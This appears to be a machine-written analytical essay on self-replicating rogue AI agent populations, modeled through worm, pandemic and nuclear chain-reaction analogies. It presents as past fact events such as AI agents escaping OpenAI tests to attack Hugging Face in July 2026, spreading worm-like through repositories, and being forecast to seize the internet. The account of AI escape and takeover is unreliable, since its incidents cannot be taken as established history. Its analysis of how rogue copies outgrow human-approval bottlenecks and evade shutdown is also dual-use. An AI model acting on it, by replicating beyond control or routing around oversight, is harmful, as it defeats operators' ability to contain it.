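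AI could also help defenders before an attack starts. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting the agents in their worm to find and fix weaknesses. A defender's agents would have advantages over an attacker's, since they can log in with permission, don't need to hide and can run on reliable hardware. But they must fix nearly every weakness, because an attacker needs only one that works.

Earlier worms suggest that finding weaknesses faster won't be enough. Microsoft had released a patch 23 days before the fast version of Code Red, 29 days before Conficker and about six months before Slammer. A patch had also been available for months before WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, but owners hadn't installed these patches. Even Microsoft was slow to do so, and Moore and colleagues found that the networks with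 the most Code Red infections belonged to the company.

AI may shorten this delay if organizations let it install patches and disconnect machines without waiting for approval, but an automatic defense can also cut off legitimate traffic. Slammer was unusually easy to block because it spread through a network port that little else on the internet needed. Moore and colleagues warned that blocking a worm that spread through ordinary web traffic could do more harm than the worm. Blocking an AI worm that downloads its model over a normal web connection would carry the same risk.

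Many vulnerable machines also belong to people who will never run defensive agents. Internet providers can help by warning customers and restricting infected devices, which Engadget says worked well against Mirai. But Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with national programs to clean up infected computers removed Conficker any faster. Some providers may have ignored Conficker because defenders had already taken control of its network, although infected machines were still open to other attackers. About 15% of the addresses infected with a more dangerous program, GameoverZeus, also appeared in the Conficker records.

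Defensive AI is therefore likely to help well-run networks first and neglected ones last. Patching was already uneven in 2001. By mid-August of that year, owners in Britain had fixed 66% of the machines that Code Red infected, compared with 13% in China. If that pattern holds, better defenses would keep AI worms out of many of the places where they could do the most damage, but the worms could still survive in a large population of old routers, cameras and office computers.

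## The comparison with pandemics

Arguments about self-copying AI often start with a pandemic because nearly everyone remembers COVID-19, while few people remember the Code Red computer worm. People use the comparison in three ways, and a flaw in one does not necessarily affect the others.

Some writers use the comparison with pandemics as a lesson about acting early. Even David Manheim (2024), in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, does not object to saying that "we have seen from COVID-19 that we need to intervene early". Others use the comparison to model spread. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* and *Share-Borne AI Virus* apply the reproduction number to groups of AI agents. Some also use it to argue for regulation. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID* reports that security researchers have begun to use the term "AI lab leak" for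 escapes like the one in July 2026. The virologist Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, mocks AI companies for regulating themselves in a way that nobody would accept from her own field.

### What a week was worth in 2020

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, estimated how many cases and deaths the country would have avoided by acting sooner. They modeled the epidemic in 3,142 counties, linked by data on commuting and other travel, and adjusted the transmission rates each day to fit the reported cases and deaths from February 21 to May 3. They then reran the epidemic with the changes in transmission that began in mid-March moved one or two weeks earlier. The version they released in May 2020 gave these results:

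| Avoided by May 3 | One week earlier | Two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cases, United States | 56.5% | 89.0% |
| Deaths, United States | 54.0% | 89.3% |
| Reported cases, New York area | 83.3% | 97.5% |
| Deaths, New York area | 85.6% | 97.8% |

For the whole country, one week came to about 35,000 deaths, with a 95% interval of roughly 28,000 to 42,000.

In the New York figures, a short delay greatly increases the number of cases. Acting one week earlier leaves a sixth of the cases, and acting two weeks earlier leaves a fortieth, which is close to a sixth of a sixth. Exponential growth with a doubling time of about 2.7 days would produce this pattern. Cases would then double about 2.6 times in each week of delay, however few there were at the start.

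Models of other outbreaks gave similar results. In *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, a study of Germany, each case at first infected 0.41 others per day and 12% of cases recovered per day. The difference is a growth rate of 0.29 per day, which doubles cases every 2.4 days. According to *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, imposing Germany's restrictions five days earlier or later would have changed the total number of cases at least threefold.

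But these are simulations, and they assume that people would have changed their behavior just as much a week earlier, when far fewer people had died. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified compliance, logistics and the economic worries that slow governments down. A Johns Hopkins review of *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* adds that the study lumps all the restrictions together and applies mainly to dense cities.

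Data from real decisions are less dramatic than the simulations. Across 37 European countries, early policies that were one standard deviation stricter were associated with 12.5 fewer deaths per 100,000 people by the end of June 2020. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that later orders were associated with a peak only about one day later when it treated timing as a continuous variable, although the effect was much stronger in the regions that acted last. At New York's doubling time, one extra day of growth adds 29% to the number of cases. The exact percentages from the simulations may be too high, but it is hard to doubt that delay increases harm.

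The same arithmetic applies to an AI population. By the response-time formula, removing every copy a week sooner would mean removing 4% as many if the population doubles every 1.5 days, and 38% as many if it doubles every five. The response is harder to carry over. In March 2020 governments could slow the virus without knowing who had it, by keeping everyone apart. The equivalent for AI would be to disconnect computers whether or not an agent was running on them, which would halt much of the economy within hours. Acting early therefore depends more on knowing where the population is than it does with a virus.

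Restrictions can also seem unnecessary while they are working. When Pei and colleagues simulated lifting them, cases kept falling for almost two weeks before a large resurgence. A company that restores its agents' internet access after an incident could be falsely reassured in the same way if new copies take time to detect.

### Spread before symptoms

SARS killed about 800 people in the outbreak that began in 2002, and then public health workers stopped it without a vaccine. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, explain how that was possible. Besides the reproduction number R, they use θ (theta), the share of infections that people pass on before they have symptoms or without ever having any. If health workers isolate a fraction ε of patients as soon as symptoms appear, the reproduction number falls to:

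R × (1 − ε × (1 − θ))

With perfect isolation, ε is 1 and this becomes R × θ. The outbreak shrinks if θ is below 1/R, meaning each patient infects fewer than one person before falling ill.

| Disease | R | θ | Perfect isolation is enough if R is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | At most 11% | 9 or more |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | 5 or more |
| Pandemic influenza | At most 21 | 30–50% | 2 to 3.3 |

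SARS patients were most infectious several days after they became ill, which left time to isolate them. Influenza can spread widely before anyone knows who has it.

An AI agent's symptoms are whatever defenders can notice, such as a strange process or an unexplained bill. So far these signs have come late or defenders have ignored them. Fraser and colleagues include in θ the infections that happen between symptoms and isolation. By that standard, θ was close to 100% in the Hugging Face attack, because almost all the agents joined before OpenAI stopped its tests, and isolation achieves almost nothing when θ is that high.

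Defenders can lower θ for AI, though, in ways that doctors can't for influenza. IBTimes UK reports that most of the attackers' actions at Hugging Face failed. Failed break-ins leave evidence before one succeeds, and the same order, with warning signs before spread, made SARS controllable. But the many failures also made the successful route harder to find, and Hugging Face needed AI tools to reconstruct it. Contact tracing should also be easier than it is for disease, because computers log their connections and investigators don't have to rely on patients' memories. However, an agent with administrator access may be able to delete the logs.

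Hidden cases also make it hard to judge how serious an outbreak is. *Detecting Presymptomatic Infection Is Necessary to Forecast Major Epidemics* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2016) examines whether forecasters can predict a major epidemic soon after the first cases. At a reproduction number of 1.5, a defender who finds one rogue AI copy and assumes it is alone would put the chance of a lasting population at one in three. If four more copies are running undetected, the chance is actually 87%.

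### Superspreaders and failed outbreaks

An average reproduction number can hide huge differences in how many people each infected person infects. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith et al., 2005) gives the example of SARS, in which a few people infected unusually many others. It found that a disease that spreads this unevenly is less likely to cause an epidemic, but that the epidemics it does cause are more explosive.

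COVID-19 shows how large the effect can be. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* estimated that about 10% of cases may have caused 80% of infections. It measured this unevenness with a parameter k, which is smaller when fewer people do more of the spreading. Its estimate of k was about 0.1. With that k and an R of 2.5, an outbreak that starts from one case has an 86% chance of dying out. If the number of infections per case followed a Poisson distribution, the chance would be 11%.

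Five separate arrivals of such a virus would all die out 47% of the time, but twenty would have a 95% chance of starting at least one lasting outbreak. Five failures therefore don't prove that the virus can't spread. Bird flu is easy to underestimate for this reason, since it has often failed to spread among people. Similarly, the failure of several rogue AI agents to establish a population is only weak evidence about the next one, particularly when a single break-in can give access to either one machine or a whole data center.

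In one run of the simulated attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 20 of the 23 infected agents traced back to a single founder.

When a disease spreads unevenly, defenders who can find the superspreaders can end an outbreak sooner, and treat fewer people, by concentrating on them than by choosing people at random. But *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* warns that it matters why someone spreads a disease so much. People with many contacts also tend to catch it early, so an outbreak can run out of them to infect. People who are highly infectious for biological reasons may be no more likely than others to catch it, so the outbreak can keep infecting new ones.

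AI populations probably have both kinds of superspreader. An agent that exchanges messages with thousands of others can catch an infection from them as well as spread one, and its operator can identify it before an outbreak. An agent that happens to break into a large cluster resembles the biological kind. Nobody can identify it in advance, but defenders can still protect the cluster. In the incidents of 2026, the superspreader was often a place, such as a package repository or a message board, which is easier to watch than an agent.

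The epidemic models also show how a developer could underestimate the spread of unsafe behavior by testing only its own models. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* lets different families of models infect each other at different rates. Suppose there are two families, and each infected agent passes unsafe behavior to an average of 0.7 agents in its own family and 0.5 in the other. The total is 1.2, so the behavior spreads. A company that tested only its own family would measure 0.7 and expect the behavior to die out.

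### Manheim's objections and the replies

Manheim argues that the differences between biological risk and AI risk outweigh the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which barely change and have evolved defenses over eons. AI could attack computers, infrastructure, economies and political systems, few of which were designed to withstand it. Countries have long experience of fighting epidemics and a treaty against biological weapons, whereas methods for limiting harm from AI were almost entirely theoretical when Manheim wrote. Rules require doctors and laboratories to report diseases to known authorities, but nobody had settled what AI companies should report, or to whom.

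Some of this reflects the politics of 2024 more than the nature of AI. In Britain, a bill before the House of Lords in August 2026 would require data centers and technology suppliers to report incidents, with a first deadline of 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK. Most of the differences also make AI look more dangerous than a pathogen, so they hardly weaken the comparison as a warning, though they do count against using it to reassure people.

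Several replies disputed the biology. One commenter pointed out that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and another doubted that any immunologist would call the field well understood. Manheim answered that immunologists at least have expensive but reliable ways to find out whether something works, while nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it.

The best reply came from a commenter called Steve, who rejected weighing similarities against differences. He wrote that he and Manheim are nearly identical in anatomy but quite different in their taste in films. In his view, a comparison fails only when the point someone is making depends on a feature that the two things don't share. Manheim agreed in principle but said that people don't make this distinction in practice, and he offered to soften his title to say that the analogy is "often" unhelpful. Another commenter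 defended using the brief analogy with beginners, because a few familiar words can convey much of the case for worrying about AI. Manheim thought that such shortcuts had started to mislead the public.

Steve is right about the logic, and Manheim may well be right about how people talk. Manheim's own examples fit Steve's test. He accepts the lesson about intervening early, which depends only on exponential growth. But he strongly opposes the claim that "AI needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are", which depends on AI laboratories resembling biological ones in many other respects.

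### Biosafety as a model for regulation

Rasmussen retells the AI incidents of 2026 as a series of virus leaks. In her story, a virus escapes from one laboratory and infects a competitor, other laboratories admit to their own leaks, and all of them keep working while announcing that their viruses are more dangerous than ever. She imagines a member of the public who soon wants outside oversight. She writes that real virologists must follow institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules.

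The satire makes a fair point about double standards, but it doesn't show that biosafety rules would work for AI, and they don't fully work even for biology. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes laboratory accidents as a persistent and well-documented source of harm, frequent though usually minor. It also warns about hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that handle dangerous materials at the margins of the rules. AI has far more people in that position, because anyone can download an open-weight model. Inspections of a few large companies wouldn't cover copies that people run on their own computers.

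Biologists and AI researchers also have different motives for accepting safety rules. Manheim observes that biologists accept them partly to protect themselves from infection. An AI researcher doesn't fall ill when an agent escapes, so an AI regulator would have to rely more on inspections and penalties.

Biosafety rules for the laboratory itself transfer best to AI. A developer can test its containment before a dangerous experiment, report every leak to an outside body and stop work until it understands the cause. OpenAI's staff noticed the message board weeks before the attack but let the tests continue, a decision that an outside body could have overruled.

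### What false alarms cost

Most small outbreaks die out, so anyone who responds to the first case will often be responding to an outbreak that would have ended on its own. At the COVID-19 figures above, 86% of alarms over a single case would look false afterwards, even though the virus could have caused a pandemic each time. Acting early can therefore produce many false alarms, and a high rate of them doesn't by itself show that the alarm is badly designed.

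An early response can still do more harm than the outbreak it is meant to stop, as happened in the United States in 1976. That February, a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the virus never spread beyond the base. Officials stopped the program in December after some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

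A response is worth making if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of a lasting outbreak, exceeds its cost. Suppose a rogue AI population has a 14% chance of lasting and would do $100 million of damage if it did. A response that reliably stops it is worth up to $14 million. Canceling a stolen API key costs almost nothing, so a provider should do it even on slight suspicion. Taking a large data center offline could cost more than $14 million and would need better evidence.

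Waiting for better evidence does little harm only if growth is slow. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* points out that an epidemic growing as fast as early COVID-19 leaves effectively no time to learn about the disease before deciding. During a one-day investigation, an AI population that doubles every five days grows by 15%, while one that doubles every hour would double 24 times if it had room to grow.

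Computer security has a problem similar to the one with vaccination, because a hurried patch can break the system it is meant to protect. IBTimes UK reports that Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, told a conference in August 2026 that organizations should now patch internet-facing devices as soon as a patch arrives and accept the risk of outages. That risk is reasonable for a company website but less so for hospital equipment. Repeated false alarms also do harm over time, since staff who have stopped work for nothing several times are more likely to ignore the next alert.

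### Which inferences survive the differences

Some conclusions from epidemics assume only that growth is proportional to size and depends on the balance between additions and losses. Two examples are that delay is very harmful and that early failures provide only weak evidence. Conclusions that depend on how viruses and bodies work are less likely to hold for AI.

A virus adapts through random mutation, while an AI agent can read about a new defense and plan around it. A reproduction number measured today may therefore be out of date next week. Even a shrinking population is a risk, because it may adapt before it dies out. At a reproduction number of 0.9, a line has ten members in total on average, including its founder. If each member has a 1% chance of finding a method that raises the number well above 1, the line has up to a 10% chance of escaping extinction. Biologists have found the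 same effect in models of viruses adapting to a new host, but agents that can reason might find improvements much more often.

People with influenza don't need each other's help to spread it, but AI agents may succeed more often in larger groups, as Crawley and Tanaka propose. If so, the behavior of a small outbreak is a poor guide to that of a large one. Acting early would also be even more valuable, because a population that defenders push below its critical size would shrink without further effort.

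Defenders can send a patch around the world in hours, whereas a vaccine takes months to develop and someone has to inject it. But many organizations don't take advantage of that speed. IBTimes UK cites a government survey in which only 34% of British businesses had a rule to install security patches within 14 days. An outbreak stops once the share of protected hosts exceeds 1 − 1/R, where R is the reproduction number. That threshold is one third when R is 1.5 and 60% when R is 2.5. If a similar share of vulnerable machines received a patch in time, a reproduction number of 1.5 would fall to just under 1, but one of 2.5 would fall only to 1.65. A population that doubled every 1.5 days would grow about 645-fold during those 14 days.

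The comparison with pandemics is least reliable when it suggests that an outbreak will end on its own. Epidemics usually decline once enough people have recovered and become immune. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* therefore finds that a brief measure that governments can use only once prevents the most infections if it starts close to the peak, because less of the outbreak can return afterwards. A computer gains no immunity from an attack, and if its owner removes the agent without fixing the flaw, another agent can infect it the same day. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the reproduction number fell below 1 only because the attack ran out of uninfected agents. Waiting for a peak therefore makes little sense against an AI population, and a temporary shutdown helps only if defenders remove every copy or use the time to fix the flaws.

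The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because an operator can switch off a server, erase the infection and restore last week's clean version, which nobody can do with a patient. When one company controls the machines, as OpenAI did in July, it can end an outbreak more completely than any health service could. This is no longer possible once copies are running on hardware whose owners don't know about them.

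## The comparison with nuclear chain reactions and nuclear proliferation

Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology often conflate a physical comparison with a political one. In the physical comparison, a chain reaction in uranium grows or dies out depending on how many further fissions each fission causes, much as an AI population depends on how many copies each copy makes. The political comparison is with the spread of nuclear weapons from one state to others after 1945. Each comparison needs its own test, because the physics of neutrons is not evidence about how governments behave.

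### How a chain reaction grows

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom usually releases two or three new neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before, so it is a reproduction number for neutrons. A reactor that starts with 1,000 neutrons has about 366 after 100 generations if k is 0.99, and about 2,700 if k is 1.01. When k is exactly 1, the number of neutrons stays level and the reactor runs at constant power.

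*CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text on a Canadian type of reactor, gives the example of a reactor running at 60% of full power when k, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the previous one, rises from 1 to 1.0005. A generation lasts about a tenth of a second, so 100 seconds contain 1,000 generations. Over that time, power rises by a factor of 1.0005^1000, or 1.65, and reaches 99%, which is slow enough to leave time to correct the increase.

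A generation lasts that long only because a small minority of neutrons are delayed. Fission releases 99.35% of neutrons immediately, and these prompt neutrons complete a generation in a thousandth of a second. The other 0.65% come from the decay of fission products, which takes almost 13 seconds on average, and they make the average generation 85 times as long. With prompt neutrons alone, the same rise in power would take one second, about as long as even a very fast shutdown system needs to take effect.

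Delayed neutrons slow the growth of a chain reaction only while the reaction needs them to keep going. Of every 100 neutrons, 99.35 are prompt, so until k reaches about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can't sustain the reaction alone and growth has to wait for the delayed ones. Above that point, the prompt neutrons are enough for growth, and the reactor is "prompt critical". At Chernobyl, power rose to an estimated 100 times the reactor's full power in less than two seconds. In an example on a training page from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, k is 1.012 and a generation takes 60 microseconds. Neutrons then multiply about sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and nearly 500 million-fold in a tenth.

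*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that a margin of only 0.65% separates a useful reactor from one that explodes. The figure is right, but it makes reactors sound more precarious than they are, since the increase of 0.0005 in the training example uses only a thirteenth of that margin. The supplement's point about understanding the physics beforehand matters more for AI. Enrico Fermi's team, which built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, already knew about delayed neutrons and could work out the rules in advance, but nobody has equations that good for AI populations.

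### What could play the part of delayed neutrons in AI

Slow steps, such as finding a target, getting a person to approve a cloud account or waiting for a new model to finish training, could hold back growth. The physics suggests that a slow step does so only if the population would shrink without the additions that depend on it.

Suppose each agent leads to an average of 0.9 further agents after one hour, through break-ins it carries out alone, and another 0.3 after 30 days, through accounts that a person has to approve. The reproduction number is 1.2. Break-ins alone would not sustain the population, so growth depends on the approvals, and the population doubles about every 19 days. Now suppose a better model raises the 0.9 to 1.1. The reproduction number rises only to 1.4, but growth no longer depends on the approvals, and the doubling time falls to about seven hours.

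A company that relies on human approval to slow the growth in its number of agents needs to know how fast they could multiply without that approval. For agents that spread by breaking into machines, the slow step may be finding targets rather than getting approval, and they could do much of that searching in advance.

Self-improvement has a similar weak point. Human decisions and long training runs now slow the loop in which AI helps build better AI. But in Anthropic's tests, the notes that copies left helped later generations without any retraining. If such improvements were large enough to lead to further improvements, the loop could continue without a new model, though the tests are far from showing improvements that large.

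Reactor operators can rely on delayed neutrons because the share of neutrons that are delayed is a fixed property of the fuel, but AI agents can look for ways around a slow step. Developers can copy a different safety feature, found in TRIGA research reactors. The IAEA notes that operators deliberately make these reactors prompt critical for short pulses, using specially designed fuel. As the fuel heats up, it becomes worse at sustaining the reaction, so the pulse ends by itself. A spending cap that stops every agent on an account when usage jumps would work in a similar way, though only on machines where the developer or provider can enforce it.

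### Copying fits the comparison better than self-improvement

The nuclear comparison is older than the idea of rogue copies. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing asked whether minds have something like a critical size, above which one idea sets off more and more others. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* describes the modern version, in which adding intelligence changes little until a critical level starts a chain reaction of improvements. AI Impacts compares this to a nuclear pile suddenly changing from inert to reactive, which it distinguishes from the jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons.

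In a reactor, the fuel and its arrangement determine the multiplication factor k, while the number of neutrons grows or shrinks. Similarly, the agents' skill and the state of the defenses largely determine an AI population's reproduction number, while the number of agents grows or shrinks. In self-improvement, however, capability both sets the pace of research and is the quantity that grows. This doesn't automatically produce a sharp threshold. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, a higher level of software does not by itself turn slowing growth into accelerating growth.

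Even for copying, the comparison leaves out the possible effect of group size. Adding neutrons to a pile doesn't raise k, so a pile with k below 1 stays subcritical however many are added. But if agents succeed more often in larger groups, a population can pass its growth threshold just by being large enough.

### Warning signs below the threshold

A reactor still produces some power when k is below 1. *CANDU Fundamentals* explains that a few neutrons keep arriving from other nuclear processes, and that each starts a short chain that dies out. The average chain contains 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Fermi's team used this effect as a warning. They measured the neutrons as they added layers to the pile and predicted when it would become critical.

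AI developers could try the same thing in a contained test by counting how many agents eventually result from each one they start. If the average rose from two to five and then to ten with successive models, the reproduction number would have risen from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.9, and the developers would know they were close to the threshold before anything had grown out of control.

The method works for reactors because operators can approach the threshold in small steps, but AI models improve in larger ones. The success rate in Palisade's copying test rose fivefold between two Claude models released about three months apart. A jump of that size could take a population from well below the threshold to well above it with no measurement in between.

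By the same arithmetic, a population below the threshold can still do harm. If criminals release 100 agents a day and the reproduction number is 0.9, each day's release eventually leads to 1,000 agents in total, including the original 100. The population persists as long as the releases continue.

### The cascade Kennedy feared

The political comparison is with nuclear proliferation, which has been slower than John F. Kennedy warned it might be. At *The President's News Conference* of March 21, 1963, he said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also imagined a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons. In 2026 nine states have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few and later dismantled them.

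Kennedy was describing what might happen "unless we are successful" in negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, a condition that people often leave out. That August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. The low number of nuclear states therefore doesn't show that his warning was wrong.

His figures are close to what exponential growth would have produced. The number of nuclear states doubled twice in 15 years, from one in 1945 to four in 1960, and two more doublings would have made 16 by 1975. But the growth up to 1960 also fits a straight line that adds one state every five years, which gives seven by 1975. That was the actual number, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons, and India, which tested a device in 1974. After that, the spread fell behind even the straight line, which would have reached 17 by 2025.

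So a cascade may never have been likely in the 1960s, but something did slow the spread later. There are several competing explanations:

- **Treaties.** Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. The timing fits, but countries with no plans for a bomb had the least to lose by signing. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.
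- **Alliances.** West Germany, Japan and South Korea relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up weapons programs. This doesn't explain Sweden, which also gave up its program but belonged to no military alliance.
- **Cost.** A weapons program is expensive, but Pakistan and North Korea completed theirs while they were poor.
- **Scarce material.** A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and hard to produce in secret. But Japan and Germany have enrichment plants and no bombs.

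The explanations probably depend on one another. Scarce material made weapons programs slow and visible, which gave allies, rivals and inspectors years to intervene. Even when one country's bomb gave another a reason to build its own, the response took time. China first tested a bomb 15 years after the Soviet Union, India 10 years after China, and Pakistan 24 years after India. An AI population that doubles in days would leave no time for such diplomacy. Its founders could also be criminals, and nobody could offer them an alliance.

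### Weights spread easily and chips do not

Stealing uranium leaves the owner with less of it, and the stolen material may be recovered, but copying model weights leaves the original in place, and nobody can recall the copies. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum post in favor of restricting dangerous models, argues that a bomb-maker with free expert advice would still have to pay for enrichment and industrial manufacturing, whereas the price of capable AI keeps falling.

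The time lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones measures how quickly a capability spreads. The Singapore Consensus put this lag at 3 to 12 months. If it is six months, open-weight models are one to two doublings behind at METR's slowest and fastest doubling times, so they can complete tasks about a half to a quarter as long as the best closed models can.

For replication, the gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the step. By May 2026, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B was producing working copies in Palisade's test twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November, though Opus 4.5 had the harder task of installing a larger model. None of the Qwen models took control of the target as reliably as Claude Opus 4, which was a year old by then.

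Falling costs widen access further. Cunningham and colleagues cite threefold and tenfold yearly gains in software efficiency. If chip prices did not change, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years at the lower rate and $1 million at the higher. The price of running models is also falling. Nvidia's figure is a drop of nearly 60% since May, but this is an average for tokens, and customers may have switched models, so it doesn't measure the change in price for a fixed capability.

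Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, because few companies can make them and inspectors can count them. But the count would need to be very accurate to stop small users. If inspectors could account for 99% of 15 million data-center chips, 150,000 would still be missing, and a population of rogue AI copies could run on far fewer. People can also use chips without possessing them, since cloud companies rent them out remotely. Chip controls are therefore much better suited to slowing a rival state's largest training runs than to stopping rogue copies.

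### Deterrence, nonproliferation and resilience

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, takes the nuclear comparison furthest. It proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking its data centers. Knowing this, states would hold back. The paper also proposes nonproliferation measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, and developers would protect model weights from theft and add safeguards against misuse. Finally, the paper calls for countries to invest in their own AI and chip industries.

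Deterrence of this kind is harder than nuclear deterrence because a nuclear state can wait for an attack and then retaliate, while rivals of an AI project must act before it succeeds. They may not know when that will be, because self-accelerating software progress can look the same as slower progress for the first year. They might attack a harmless project or wait too long. The threat also works only against a government with data centers to lose, not against copies of an AI system scattered over rented and hijacked machines.

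In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation as the main defense. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that governments would need ever harsher controls as training became cheaper. They also argue that concentrating AI in a few companies would create single points of failure, because a flaw in one popular model would affect everything built on it, and they compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They prefer resilience, or preparing society to limit and recover from harm wherever it starts.

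*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum reply, argues that gradual impact doesn't make AI an ordinary technology, because its effects can start gradually and still become unprecedented. Its author nonetheless thinks the two writers it answers may be right about policy, since slowing down defenders would be especially dangerous if AI is not normal. The journalist Derek Thompson draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that AI's dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

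Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They concede that an attacker, unlike a business, doesn't need years to adopt a new technology, but they believe publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by at most a few months, so nonproliferation can delay attackers only that long. Maintaining it would mean restricting open-weight models and paid access to closed ones, then doing the same for each later technology. They point to the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which it eventually abandoned, and encryption later became the basis of online banking.

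Kapoor and Narayanan base their case for resilience on how defenders adapted to earlier shocks. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders used them to make systems safer. They also credit better patching with controlling computer worms, but that record is less reassuring than they suggest, because owners repeatedly failed to install available patches. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that adapting was painful, that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and that the US government is bad at the coordination that resilience requires.

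Nonproliferation keeps capable models away from criminals, which reduces the number of attempts to found an AI population. Resilience measures, such as patching systems and shutting agents down faster, reduce the reproduction number. While that number stays well above 1, reducing attempts helps little, because one success is enough. Resilience is therefore the more important defense against self-sustaining growth. Restricting access matters more for harms that need only one success and don't require the AI to copy itself, such as an engineered pathogen.

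A few months' delay is still useful if defenders use it to fix flaws, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that giving defenders early access could help. The hardest disagreement is over open-weight releases, which give defenders better tools but also give rogue agents a model to copy. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favor such releases, acknowledge that they could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course. Governments would have good reason to do so if each agent in a contained test led to ten others, up from two with the previous model.

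## What experts forecast and what developers' safety rules assume

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked devices. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even $200 billion would be about 20 times the usual estimate of NotPetya's damage.

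Amodei described what a swarm might be able to do between March and September 2027, but did not predict that one would do it. He had in mind agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face in July, but more capable. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, notes that Amodei gave few specifics and seems to have extrapolated from that attack, which happened in a test with safety classifiers switched off.

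The security specialists Sabin quotes disagreed. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thought persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought taking over the whole internet was nearly impossible, because it has so many different networks and technologies. Both could be right, since how widely ordinary worms spread has been a poor predictor of the damage they did. Amodei's damage estimate could therefore hold even if a takeover never happened.

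Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute objected that although an ordinary botnet costs very little to run, an AI swarm needs models and compute, which a provider can cut off or attackers must pay for. Zhou and Freeman's tests a month later suggested that attackers could avoid that cost by using hijacked household devices. But those devices have so little computing power that Lee's objection still holds for work that needs a lot of reasoning.

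A weaker objection to Amodei's date is that a worm could not spread fast enough. If infections doubled every four days, a worm could grow from one device to two million in 12 weeks, and to ten billion in 19 weeks if every device were vulnerable. Earlier worms stopped growing when they ran out of vulnerable machines, so the forecast depends mostly on how many kinds of devices an agent could break into, which nobody has measured.

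### Forecasts of different events

Other specialists commented after Zhou and Freeman's post appeared in October. Engadget interviewed Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI laboratories and governments, and Michael Bailey, the Georgia Tech botnet researcher. Geo.tv (2026) quoted Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The people in the table were not all forecasting the same thing.

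| Who | Judgement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A misaligned swarm could be able to take over the internet by March to September 2027 | The July attack and the pace of AI progress |
| Zhou and Freeman | Small models will match GLM-5.2 in a simplified replication test by the end of 2026, and small replicators may be possible soon after | Extrapolation from test results |
| Canal | Summer 2027 is when he would have expected to be really worried about self-replicating models | Professional judgement |
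| Bailey | Self-replicating models will come, but their form and consequences are an open question | Professional judgement |
| Ji | The likelihood of AI models spreading autonomously is unknown, neither zero nor certain | Professional judgement |

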